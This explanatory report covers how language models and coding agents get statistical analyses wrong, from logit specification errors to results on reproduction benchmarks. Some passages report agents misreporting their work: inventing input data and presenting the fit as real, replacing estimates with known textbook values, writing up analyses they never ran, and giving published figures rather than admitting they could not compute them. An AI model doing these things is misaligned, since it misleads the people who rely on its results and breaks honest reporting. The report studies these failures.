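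They argue that later evaluation worsens the problem because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75.

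This argument explains invented facts better than invented estimates. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but it has almost no chance of guessing a whole table of coefficients correctly to three decimals, so a test that checked the table would almost never reward the guess. The pressure to invent estimates probably comes more from graders who don't check them.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how that pressure enters training. Developers collect human judgements of a language model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. Raters who don't fit the statistical model themselves may well choose a full table of coefficients over a reply admitting that nothing was run. The paper's argument concerns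 confident answers in general, so applying it to statistical output is an inference.

Training a language model to admit that it has run no code looks feasible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models judge their own uncertainty reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof has little bearing on unrun code, because the session record makes it easy to check whether a program ran.

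Instead of adding more tests for hallucination, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main existing benchmarks are scored, so that admitting uncertainty no longer scores lower than guessing. In statistical work, that would mean scoring "not estimated" above a table that nobody can reproduce.

### Does running code end fabrication?

Agents can run code, so they have less need to make up results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often they still do. Its 100 research tasks were based on published papers from seven scientific fields, with the papers' findings withheld. Eight language models, each using software that let it run code, attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total. The instructions for the 70 open-ended tasks told the agents to inspect real output and "never fabricate a plausible-looking number".

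A language-model judge then read each run's code, logs, data and report, and the researchers sorted the faults it found into 45 patterns. They define one of these, result hallucination, as fabricating metrics, data tables or charts during the analysis. The judge found it in 125 of the 800 runs (15.6%) and reported it with reservations in another 30. The table also lists a broader fault, in which claims in the report can't be traced to executed code or logs.

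| Language model (100 runs each) | Result hallucination | Untraceable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 68 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36 | 77 |

Fei and colleagues call result hallucination "empirically rare". This description fits the two Claude models but not Qwen3.7-Max, which hallucinated results in more than a third of its runs. GPT-5-mini had a low rate, but it stopped early in 44 runs, which left fewer results to fabricate, and in 61 runs it cited made-up literature or used data of untraceable origin.

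The strongest models rarely invented results, yet nearly half of their reports contained claims that nothing in the run supported. Fei and colleagues observe that agents tend to write up the work they meant to do. The file that would reveal the mismatch is usually in the agent's own working directory, but the agent never checks the report against it.

These rates are approximate. The judge agreed well with human experts on 50 runs (kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for result hallucination alone. They also required the judge to find a minimum number of problems in each run and sent back analyses that found too few, which may have inflated the counts.

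#### A real calculation on invented data

One of their cases shows how results can be fabricated even when an agent runs code. An agent running MiniMax-M3 was doing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, on weight gain at different doses. It needed the average weight gain in each group of each trial. When it fetched one source, the reply was that the figures were in images of tables, which could not be read, and that values could not be made up in their place.

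The agent then made them up in code. Comments in its script described a reconstruction from an assumed weight gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group. It combined that assumption with fragments of description from the papers, filled in the missing averages and ran a standard pooling procedure. The report gave an effect of −2.55 at the 15% dose, with a p-value of 0.047. (The effect is a difference between groups, measured in standard deviations.)

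Fei and colleagues treat this as a borderline case because some of the inputs were genuine and the agent labelled the step a reconstruction, but it is still a serious failure for anyone relying on the result. A program did compute the effect and the p-value, so anyone who independently re-estimated them from the agent's data file would get the same values. The problem would only show up if someone compared the data file with the original papers.

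#### Which kinds survive

An agent that can run code has little need to invent estimates, provided that it has the data and the fit works. It may still invent the inputs, as in the meta-analysis, or invent figures when it writes up the results. In another run, GPT-5-mini reported that removing half the connections in a neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The figure in its results file is 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved this figure in the text, based on an assumption its code never tested.

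The 25 successful cereal fits show that default coefficients become much rarer, but an agent can still replace an estimate with a fixed value. GLM-5.2 had to learn the behaviour of Lorenz-96, a standard toy model of the atmosphere, from observations. Its code estimated the forcing constant at 8.004, then discarded the estimate and used the textbook value of 8. The forecast error was exactly zero because the agent had rebuilt the simulator that produced the test data, and the judge ruled the run invalid.

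Running code offers little protection against recalled findings, because an agent can build a known answer into the calculation. DeepSeek V4 Pro already had the published decomposition temperatures of four compounds. It fitted six free parameters to those temperatures, matched them to within about 0.1 degrees and presented the result as a discovered mechanism. A lenient automatic grader gave its conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the original paper. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the language models may have seen the public observations in the cereal data before. The agent demonstrably fitted its coefficients to the cereal data, but earlier exposure could have guided its choice of specification.

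Miscopied output is the only kind of uncomputed estimate that requires code execution, since without a run there is nothing to copy. In a task with six sub-problems, one agent claimed in its log that it had beaten the reference on five, but the scores in the same log show that it had beaten it on four. Other errors in transferring data are easier to notice because they make the program fail. When GPT-6 Luna worked as the agent in the lottery task, ten of its 100 final programs failed, eight of them because of errors in reading back data that it had saved. A changed digit in a table of coefficients would not have stopped the program.

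## Why do missing constants, wrong signs and failed convergence matter?

Estimates from a real fit can still mislead if the specification is faulty. In the 2026 version of their study, Sfeir and colleagues rejected 25 of the 150 specifications from the suggestion experiments for lacking constants, failing to converge or giving time or cost a positive coefficient. Leaving out a constant can reverse the sign of a coefficient, and adding one too many can stop a fit from converging.

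### What a constant does to the other estimates

The role of a constant follows from the condition for a maximum. Let y_nj be 1 if traveller n chose mode j and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is then

LL = Σ_n Σ_j y_nj ln(P_nj)

At the maximum, its slope with respect to every parameter is zero. A small rise in the utility V_nj raises ln(P_nj) by 1 − P_nj times that amount and lowers the log-probability of each other mode by P_nj times that amount. The slope of one traveller's contribution with respect to V_nj is therefore y_nj − P_nj. The constant for mode j adds the same amount to V_nj for everyone, so its slope is the sum over all travellers, and at the maximum

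Σ_n (y_nj − P_nj) = 0

The number of travellers who chose mode j equals the sum of all travellers' predicted probabilities of choosing it. With four modes and three free constants, this condition holds directly for three modes, and it holds for the fourth because each traveller's probabilities add up to one. A full set of constants therefore makes the predicted shares equal the observed shares.

A shared time coefficient imposes only the condition Σ_n Σ_j (y_nj − P_nj) × time_nj = 0, so the predicted shares can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out when weighted by travel time.

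An invented example shows the damage. For half of a group of commuters the car is 5 minutes slower than the bus, and for the other half it is 25 minutes slower. The car's utility minus the bus's is 1.5 − 0.05 × (minutes slower), so people dislike delay but like the car for reasons that are not in the data. A modeller who leaves out the constant has to find a single time coefficient b that satisfies

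5 × (0.777 − P_5) + 25 × (0.562 − P_25) = 0

where P_5 and P_25 are the predicted car shares in the two groups. The solution is b = +0.018.

| Car slower by | Actual car share | Predicted without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.777 | 0.523 |
| 25 minutes | 0.562 | 0.613 |
| Average | 0.670 | 0.568 |

Without a constant in the model, travellers seem to like delay. The car is slower for everyone, yet most people take it, so the model can only predict a majority for the car if delay adds to its utility. Nothing in the fitting would indicate a problem. With 1,000 commuters, the search would converge and the positive coefficient on delay would be about five standard errors from zero.

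If the car were 5 or 25 minutes faster instead, the same omission would give a time coefficient of −0.147, almost three times the true value of −0.05. The sign would be right, so checking it would not reveal the error.

The same happens with real data. In *Exercise 1*, Train and Croissant (2025) fit a multinomial logit to the choice of heating system in 900 new Californian houses, first with only installation cost and yearly operating cost, then with four constants added.

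| Heating system | Observed share | Predicted without constants | Predicted with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, central | 63.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Gas, room | 14.3% | 24.0% | 14.3% |
| Electric, room | 9.3% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| Electric, central | 7.1% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Heat pump | 5.6% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

Any multinomial logit with a full set of constants produces an exact match once the search reaches the maximum, so the match in the last column is not evidence that the second specification is good. A mismatch is more informative, because it means that constants are missing or the search stopped too early.

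A modeller has to look at subgroups to learn more from shares. Hess and Palma (2026) do this in the *Apollo* manual with 7,000 hypothetical choices by the same 500 travellers as in the intercity data. Their model reproduces the overall shares but predicts about 24 bus trips by business travellers, who chose the bus only 8 times. They suggest letting the constants differ for business travellers.

### Why the log-likelihood can hide the omission

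Of GPT-4o's five specifications without constants, three fitted about as well as the textbook model and two far worse. The AIC values that Sfeir and colleagues published help to explain the difference, because rearranging the AIC formula gives the number of parameters:

k = AIC/2 + LL

The three specifications that fitted well, at −1,022 to −1,028, have eight parameters each. The two that fitted badly, at −1,106 and −1,123, have two each, as does a specification from o4-mini-high that also lacked constants and reached −1,121. In Apollo's printout for these data, a model with only constants reaches −1,085, so all three two-parameter specifications fit worse than a model that leaves out time and cost.

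Eight parameters are enough for separate coefficients by mode, which can stand in for constants. In the worked table at the start, air has a constant of −0.8, a travel time of 80 minutes and a time coefficient of −0.01. If a modeller drops the constant but gives air its own time coefficient, a value of −0.02 produces the same utility for an 80-minute flight. The model fits almost as well if most flights take about that long. But the implied value of time by air doubles from £15 to £30 an hour, because the coefficient now also reflects whatever else people dislike about flying. A planner who used it would overestimate what passengers would pay for a faster flight.

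### When leaving constants out is reasonable

Some surveys offer "option A" and "option B", which differ only in their listed attributes. The labels mean nothing, so they have no average appeal for a constant to capture. A constant can still be a useful test, because respondents sometimes favour the option on the left, as Hess and Palma note.

Leaving out the constants for named options such as car and rail means assuming that the measured variables describe each option completely, or that unmeasured factors matter equally for all of them. Some travel researchers accepted that assumption in the 1970s, but it is hard to defend for the intercity data, which contain nothing on comfort or reliability.

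A constant is also less useful when the option is new. To forecast demand for an improved electric heating system, Train and Croissant had to use the existing system's constant, although the data cannot show whether buyers would like the new system as much.

### Why a fit fails to converge

The log-likelihood of a multinomial logit with utilities linear in the parameters has no local maxima below the global maximum. More complicated models can have them, and *Get me out of this hole* (Hess, Bunch and Daly, 2025) examines the risk that estimation stops at one. When estimation of a simple logit fails, the cause is more likely to be the specification, the data or the arithmetic.

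#### Redundant parameters

SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains that a choice model has no overall intercept because only differences in utility matter. A language model that treated a choice model like an ordinary regression, where an intercept is standard, might give every mode its own constant.

Suppose that 1,000 travellers split evenly between car and bus, and that both modes have a free constant. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the log-likelihood curves, is

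| | Car constant | Bus constant |
|---|---|---|
| Car constant | −250 | 250 |
| Bus constant | 250 | −250 |

Raising the car and bus constants by the same amount leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and infinitely many pairs of values give the same maximum. Standard errors come from inverting the Hessian, which has no inverse here. If the modeller sets the car constant to zero, the Hessian reduces to a single second derivative of −250, and the standard error of the bus constant is 1/√250, or 0.063.

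Rounding can turn the zero curvature slightly positive, and the software then warns of a saddle point, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. This may have happened to jayb, a user of Apollo's forum, whose logit in *MNL for Case 1 BWS* returned that warning and left some results blank. The model converged once jayb held one constant fixed. A reply to a similar warning on the forum recommends new starting values, which is sensible for complicated models with several peaks but cannot repair a redundant constant.

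Before the search, Apollo tests whether changing each parameter affects the likelihood. This test catches an income coefficient shared by all modes, because it cancels out of every comparison between them. The test should not catch a surplus constant, because changing any one constant alone affects the likelihood.

#### Separation

Sometimes a coefficient has no finite best estimate. If no business traveller in a sample takes the bus, the model fits better the further the constant for business trips by bus falls. With 100 such travellers, cutting their probability of taking the bus from 5% to 1% raises the log-likelihood by about 4.1, and cutting it to 0.1% adds another 0.9. The gains shrink until the software stops, sometimes reporting convergence with a huge coefficient and an even larger standard error.

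The intercity data may come close to this. Business travellers made 2,310 of the hypothetical choices and picked the bus 8 times. At that rate, about one of the roughly 330 business trips among the 1,000 real trips would be by bus. The adjustment Hess and Palma suggest for the larger data set could therefore fail on the smaller one.

#### Scaling and starting values

The curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the units of the variables. If one variable is income in pounds, at around 40,000, and another is a yes-or-no variable, the log-likelihood can curve more than a billion times as steeply along one coefficient as along the other. Rounding errors then make the smaller curvature unreliable. Measuring income in tens of thousands of pounds usually fixes this without changing the model. Apollo can also rescale parameters during the search and convert them back afterwards.

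Starting values matter less in a simple logit, but extreme ones can prevent the search from beginning. With a cost coefficient of −10, a £90 flight has a utility near −900, and a computer rounds exp(−900) to zero. If somebody took that flight while cheaper modes were available, the logarithm of its probability is minus infinity. Hess and Palma demonstrate the problem using a model of survey ratings with a deliberate bug. One threshold starts at 50 while the others start at 2, so the model gives zero probability to the top rating, which some respondents chose. Starting a simple logit with all coefficients at zero avoids this problem because every available option then has the same probability.

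An error message may not show which of these causes produced it. Another forum user, Lukas, got "Singular Hessian, cannot calculate s.e." from a logit with only constants, and different starting values did not help. The message means that the Hessian has no inverse, which can result from a redundant parameter, separation or bad scaling.

### How to read a convergence report

Apollo's printout for the nine-parameter model of the intercity trips shows what a healthy fit looks like.

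| Line | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation diagnosis | Relative function convergence | Further steps would hardly improve the log-likelihood |
| Hessian properties | Negative definite | The surface curves downward in every direction |
| Maximum eigenvalue | −0.797 | Curvature in the flattest direction |
| Reciprocal of condition number | 0.000000039 | Flattest curvature divided by steepest |

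The convergence message alone is weak evidence of a unique maximum, since a search on a flat ridge also stops improving. The Hessian lines check for such a ridge. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along one of the surface's main directions, and all of them should be negative. If any is zero or positive, the fit has not found a unique maximum.

An eigenvalue of 0.797 corresponds to a standard error of 1/√0.797, or about 1.12 units of utility, for one combination of parameters. The estimate of that combination is imprecise, but this does not mean the estimation failed.

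The small reciprocal on the last line usually doesn't indicate a problem. A second printout from Apollo (2025) is for a nested logit, which puts similar options into groups. Its maximum eigenvalue is −4.50 and its reciprocal is 0.000000042, and that fit is also sound. Ratios this small are largely due to the choice of units. Measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes would divide the curvature along a time coefficient by 3,600 without changing the predictions. A language model that flagged every small reciprocal as a failure would therefore reject good fits.

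The number of steps can also indicate a problem with the model. The nine-parameter fit took eight steps and the nested logit took seven, far below Apollo's default limit of 200. Hess and Palma treat reaching that limit as a possible sign of a problem with the model, so raising the limit should not be the first response.

In more advanced models, an estimation report that shows no problems can still be wrong. Mixed logit, for example, uses random draws to approximate an average over people's differing tastes. Hess and Palma warn that with too few draws, an overspecified model may converge and appear identified, then fail with more. Bayesian estimation samples parameter values instead of searching for a maximum, so it needs different convergence checks.

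### What probably went wrong in the failed specifications

Sfeir and colleagues marked which specifications failed to converge but not why. The fit scores give some hints. Gemma 3's first failed specification in Experiment 4 had a log-likelihood of −1,030.97 and an AIC of 2,079.93, so

k = 2,079.93/2 − 1,030.97 ≈ 9

Other language models reached a log-likelihood of exactly −1,030.97 with the six-parameter textbook model. Adding three redundant parameters to that model would leave the log-likelihood unchanged, whereas three that fitted only noise would raise it by about 1.5 on average and have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving it unchanged to two decimals.

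Gemma's second failed specification has the same log-likelihood with ten parameters. Mistral's Le Chat had two failed specifications with a log-likelihood of −1,030.97, one with seven parameters and one with eight. The textbook model would have seven parameters if its author forgot to fix the car's constant.

This remains an inference, because the published parameter counts are not fully reliable. Two specifications that the study does not mark as failed, one from Gemini 2.5 Flash and one from Le Chat, have the same log-likelihood and the same AIC of 2,079.93. The AIC and BIC in the study's summary imply that Le Chat's specification has six parameters, not nine. The utility formulas would show whether the inference is correct.

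If redundancy explains these failures, they are easy to repair, because deleting the surplus parameters would recover the ordinary textbook model without changing the predicted probabilities. Other failures seem to have a different cause. The Gemma specification with the best log-likelihood in Experiment 5, −955.06, had 32 parameters for 1,000 choices. It may contain redundant terms, but the data may also be insufficient to estimate so many parameters. In that situation, Hess and Palma advise starting with the simplest model and adding to it gradually. A language model that proposes all its specifications in one reply, without fitting any, can't adjust later specifications when an earlier one fails.

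### When a positive cost coefficient is an error

When a cost coefficient is positive, the first things to check for are mistakes such as a missing constant, a swapped column or a cost entered with the wrong sign.

An omitted variable can have the same effect. Suppose first-class tickets cost £40 more, the true cost coefficient is −0.04, and first-class comfort is worth 2 units of utility. The higher fare subtracts 1.6 units and the comfort adds 2, for a net gain of 0.4. If the data do not record the class of travel and all the variation in fares comes from it, the estimated cost coefficient is 0.4/40, or +0.01. This coefficient correctly describes who buys which ticket, but it would wrongly predict that raising fares attracts more passengers.

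Noise can also produce wrong signs, and at least one becomes more likely as a specification adds coefficients. If the true cost coefficient is one standard error below zero, its estimate will be positive 16% of the time. With four such cost coefficients and independent errors, the chance of at least one positive estimate is about 50%.

The rejected specifications fit this explanation. In the 2026 version, Sfeir and colleagues flagged five specifications for a positive time or cost coefficient, and the AIC values of those five imply 8, 16, 17, 26 and 38 parameters. Specifications from the closed-weight language models and Le Chat averaged between 7 and 11 parameters. A positive estimate well within two standard errors of zero is a reason to merge coefficients and fit the model again, while one many standard errors above zero is a reason to look for a mistake or a missing variable.

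#### Positive coefficients that are not wrong

Sometimes a positive effect of price or travel time is real. Buyers may take a high price as a sign of quality, or enjoy the status that comes with it, and some travellers like a long scenic ride. These explanations need support from outside the model, because a modeller can invent one for almost any sign.

More often, a positive coefficient in the table is only part of an effect. In Hess and Palma's model of the hypothetical trips, the cost coefficient is −0.076 and the interaction between cost and business travel is +0.033. The interaction is positive because business travellers mind the cost less. Their total cost coefficient at average income is −0.043, which is negative, as expected. A script that rejected any model with a positive coefficient with "cost" in its name would reject this sound model.

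Curved effects can create the opposite problem. If utility contains −0.02 × cost + 0.0001 × cost², the main coefficient is negative, but beyond £100 each additional pound makes the trip more attractive. The sign test therefore has to check the effect of an additional pound for every kind of traveller, over the whole range of costs in the data.

A modeller, or an agent told that cost must have a negative effect, can force the sign by constraining the cost coefficient to stay below zero, but this is a poor remedy. Hess and Palma generally advise against constraints because the estimate will probably move to the boundary, the fit will be worse and the real problem will be hidden. For cost, the boundary is zero, which would mean that fares have no effect.

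#### Correct signs from a bad model

A worse model can look better when judged by the signs and significance of its coefficients. In the heating data, Train and Croissant's model without constants gives both costs a negative coefficient, as expected, and each is more than 14 standard errors from zero. With constants, both coefficients are still negative but less precise, at 2.5 standard errors from zero for installation cost and 4.5 for operating cost.

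Without constants, the ratio of the coefficients implies that buyers would pay only $0.73 once to save $1 every year, an implausible discount rate of 136% a year. With constants, they would pay $4.56, a discount rate of 22%. Train and Croissant still find that rather high but can explain it, since the builder chooses the system and someone else pays the running costs.

The difference matters for policy. The model with constants predicts that a 10% rebate on installation would raise the share of heat pumps from 5.6% to 6.4%. A rough calculation with the other model's coefficients gives a rise from 8.7% to about 15%.

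### Why an insignificant cost coefficient ruins the value of time

The value of time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so it becomes unstable as the cost coefficient approaches zero. Suppose both coefficients are −0.010 and the cost coefficient has a standard error of 0.008. The range within two standard errors of the cost coefficient is −0.026 to +0.006, which includes zero.

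| Cost coefficient | Value of time |
|---|---|
| −0.026 | £23 an hour |
| −0.010 | £60 an hour |
| −0.002 | £300 an hour |
| +0.006 | −£100 an hour |

Between the last two rows, the value of time rises without limit and then becomes a large negative number. The estimate of £60 has the right sign, but the data are compatible with almost any figure above £23.

Software can obscure this. Apollo computes standard errors for ratios with the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimate. Hess and Palma call the calculation exact, and the method works well when the cost coefficient is many standard errors from zero. Here, if the time coefficient has a standard error of 0.001 and the two estimates are uncorrelated, the method gives £60 with a standard error of about £48. An interval of two standard errors either side runs from −£37 to £157. This range is finite and leaves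 out many values consistent with the data.

This explains some of the very high values of time in the Claude models' specifications, where Sfeir and colleagues found insignificant cost coefficients. Such values also distort averages, since one ratio with a denominator near zero can outweigh dozens of sensible ones. In Hess and Palma's model of the hypothetical trips, by contrast, the cost coefficient is 36 standard errors from zero. The value of time by car for a non-business traveller on an average income is £10.32 an hour, and moving the cost coefficient by two standard errors changes that value by only about 60 pence.

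## Do newer models that run their own code still get the statistics wrong?

Yes, but the mistakes now tend to come before the calculation, when an agent prepares the data or chooses the analysis. If it fits the model with ordinary statistical software, the coefficients are usually right for the specification and data it used. Agents do best at carrying out an analysis that somebody else has described.

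Benchmarks of these skills compare an agent's answer with an answer key. Several keys contain only one analysis where others would be defensible, and language models wrote parts of some keys, so an agent can lose points without making a statistical error.

### Carrying out a described analysis

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of published research, had already confirmed that the papers' original data and code produced the published results.

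A language model first described each paper's methods without the findings and removed the numbers from the paper's tables. The agent received the description, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write Python code to fill in the tables. It did not have access to the paper or the authors' code. In early trials where agents could access the results, they often copied them.

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of language model and agent software. Depending on the combination, the agents produced 67% to 88% of the coefficients, and 75% to 91% of those had the same sign as the original. Answering "positive" every time would have been right for 68%, so 75% is a poor result.

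The best combination was GPT-5.4 with the open-source software OpenCode. More than 80% of the coefficients it produced fell within the original 95% confidence interval. It left about 14% of the coefficients blank, so the share of all coefficients within the interval is closer to 70%.

The confidence interval is also a lenient standard. It shows how much an estimate might change in a new sample, but the agents had the original sample, so a faithful reconstruction should produce the same number. Kohler and colleagues also graded each value, giving an A to those within 2% of the original. Even the best agents averaged an A on only about a quarter of the tables.

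Many of the differences came from incomplete or inaccurate descriptions in the papers. One paper didn't disclose how its data coded party membership. Claude Opus 4.6 treated code 100 as Democrats, while GPT-5.4 correctly used 200. Both scripts ran. A language model traced the causes of such differences and found problems with the papers' descriptions most often. Human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked, so the ranking is rough.

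The software around the language model also affected the results. GPT-5.4 matched 91% of signs in OpenCode but only 75% in a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode it took more than twice as many actions as the other combinations of model and software, and cost more.

#### More and less help than a description

Two other studies differed in how much of the original material they gave agents. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, supplied the original code and data. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents rebuild most of the data sets from financial databases before estimating anything.

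| Study | What the agents had | Language models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Original data and code | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 93.4% and 62.1% of 221 tasks correct |
| Kohler and colleagues | Original data, description of methods | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode (best of seven) | Over 80% of produced coefficients within the original interval |
| Gao and Xiao | The paper, usually without the authors' data | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 42% of 305 main estimates reproduced |

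The table shows a pattern but not a controlled comparison, because the papers, models and criteria all differ. The 42% also depends on more than the agents' performance. The databases have changed since the original authors used them, the agents had to substitute another source for at least one input in 77 of the 324 papers, and some of the published estimates may be impossible for anyone to reproduce. Agents reproduced the main estimate 46 percentage points more often when they found the authors' data or code, although they found these for only 20 papers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that agents with complete replication packages reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers they tried.

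Somebody else's code can be hard to run because old scripts refer to folders on the author's computer or need missing packages. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed every such problem, while GPT-5.3-Codex failed to get a result in 17.8% of tasks.

Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to report that. Both agents did so every time when they didn't have the published paper. When the researchers added the paper to the files, the share of correct answers on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Opus 4.6 and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the agents tended to give the published number instead of reporting that they could not compute it.

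Reproducing research in general remains hard for the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), at 59%, but that benchmark covers twelve research areas and does not isolate statistics.

### Preparing the data

Mistakes in data preparation can be silent errors. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured them for eight open-weight language models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Researchers with confidential records need such models because they are often not allowed to send personal data to an outside company.

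The data came from Next Steps, a survey that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. The 20 tasks required 102 variables, such as sex, body mass index and household income, many of which combine answers from several rounds of the survey. The prompts included the logic for each variable. Each agent wrote and ran R code and attempted every task three times. A program then compared the resulting data with a reference version cell by cell.

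| Language model | Variables created | Created and correct | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.3% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 52.6% | 38.3% |

Ministral 3 got nearly half of the requested columns wrong, but a user who checked only that the columns existed would have seen little difference between it and the best model. The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable because it could not follow the agent software's required reply format. Variables with near-universal definitions, such as body mass index, were easy, but no model completed the task on housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey.

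#### How one wrong code reversed a coefficient

Nixon and colleagues then ran simple regressions on the prepared data. In the reference data, people who were in paid work at 19 had incomes at 32 that were £38.64 lower than those who were not. In the data Ministral 3 prepared, their incomes were £10.60 higher. Its script had labelled some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, the code for a missing value, and had run without warnings.

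An invented example shows how such a slip can reverse a sign. Suppose that people who worked at 19 now earn £500 a week on average and the others earn £540, a difference of −£40. Income is missing for 5% of the workers and 15% of the others. If the code turns each missing income into the lowest income band, worth about £12 a week, the averages become

0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 12 = £475.60 for the workers

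0.85 × 540 + 0.15 × 12 = £460.80 for the others

The difference is now +£14.80. The sign changes because missing answers are more common in one group, and a larger sample would not help.

The same bug raised the estimated income gap between two ethnic groups from about £54 to £165. The 95% confidence interval includes zero without the bug but runs from £106 to £224 with it, so the gap would have looked large and reliable to a reader.

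Data from Gemma 4 31B, the best model, gave exactly the reference coefficients in all six regressions. This is encouraging, but each regression had only one explanatory variable, and the model got about 14% of the 102 variables wrong. The results also depended on detailed instructions. With short prompts that named only the variables and their categories, at most 63.1% of the variables a model created were correct.

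The answer key is fairly strong, because experienced researchers wrote the reference scripts and someone else reviewed them, but it still contains choices that could have gone another way. For ethnicity, Gemma 4 used the category labels from earlier survey rounds, while the researchers used the more general ones from later rounds. When Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, Gemma 4's share of correct variables rose from 86.2% to 94.4%, which means that much of the disagreement was about how to code missing values. Some of these differences are a matter of convention, but the income bug shows that they can also change a finding.

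Larger models probably make fewer of these mistakes, though Nixon and colleagues did not test any. *SleuthBench* (2026) asks models about signals hidden in tables. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could run Python, answered about 86% of its data quality questions correctly. They did worse on questions about how much a variable contributes to a result, where Fable 5 scored 45% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%.

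### Choosing the analysis

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks that give an agent only a question and a data set. The tasks come from published papers in economics and biology and from teaching materials in medical statistics. For each one, the agent chooses a statistical test, runs it in R, reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect) and decides whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

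P-Bench scores the decision alone and also a stricter standard, which requires the p-value to be close to the reference. To compare p-values, Miao and colleagues convert them to z-scores:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The two z-scores must differ by less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.04, z is 2.05. An answer of 0.02 (z = 2.33) passes, while 0.01 (z = 2.58) fails even though it leads to the same decision.

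| Model | Easy tasks: decision | Easy: decision and p-value | Hard tasks: decision | Hard: decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4's 58.3% on the hard tasks is weak, since a coin toss would get about half of the decisions right. DeepSeek's lower figure includes answers that the scoring program could not read, which count as wrong.

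The hard tasks use methods that need careful specification or contain deliberately damaged data. One task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the purity of the sample. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme outliers but fitted a linear regression anyway, and the outliers produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of outliers, found no significant relationship.

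To address these errors, the researchers built Fisher-R1 by training a small open-weight coding model on simulated tasks. The model learned first from worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then by trial and error, where 90% of the reward depended on how close the p-value was to the reference and 10% on the decision. The 14-billion-parameter version beat GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, but two-thirds of its answers still failed the strict standard.

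Its remaining errors support the distinction between choosing an analysis and carrying it out. Miao and colleagues examined 213 failures of a smaller version and attributed 78 to the specification or design, 65 to the handling of damaged data and 36 to code or answers that did not work. They found no case in which the agent miscalculated the p-value after getting the sample and specification right.

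#### What a single reference analysis is worth

The reference p-values in P-Bench come from logged runs of real code, and trained statisticians audited every task. However, each task has only one reference analysis, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several procedures may be defensible. Even the tumour example is somewhat debatable, since a regression and a rank test answer slightly different questions. In Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents analysed the same stock-market data and differed largely because of choices that published research accepts. Many of their analyses would have failed against a single reference. The strict scores therefore probably understate how often an agent's analysis is reasonable.

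#### Code that runs and still gives the wrong effect

In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on estimating the effect of a policy or event. The benchmark covers four econometric designs, including difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, and regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff.

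Seven language models each had one attempt to write R code for each of 100 simulated data sets, and the researchers ran the code afterwards. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran without an error, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed verification. Of the 66, 40 gave an estimate too far from the reference, and 26 gave no estimate that the scoring procedure could detect.

"Too far" meant more than 50% away, a very loose standard. With a 10% tolerance, the failure rate was 27.2%. Failure rates also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet's code passed 98% of the time when it ran, while 35 of Kimi's 45 working programs failed.

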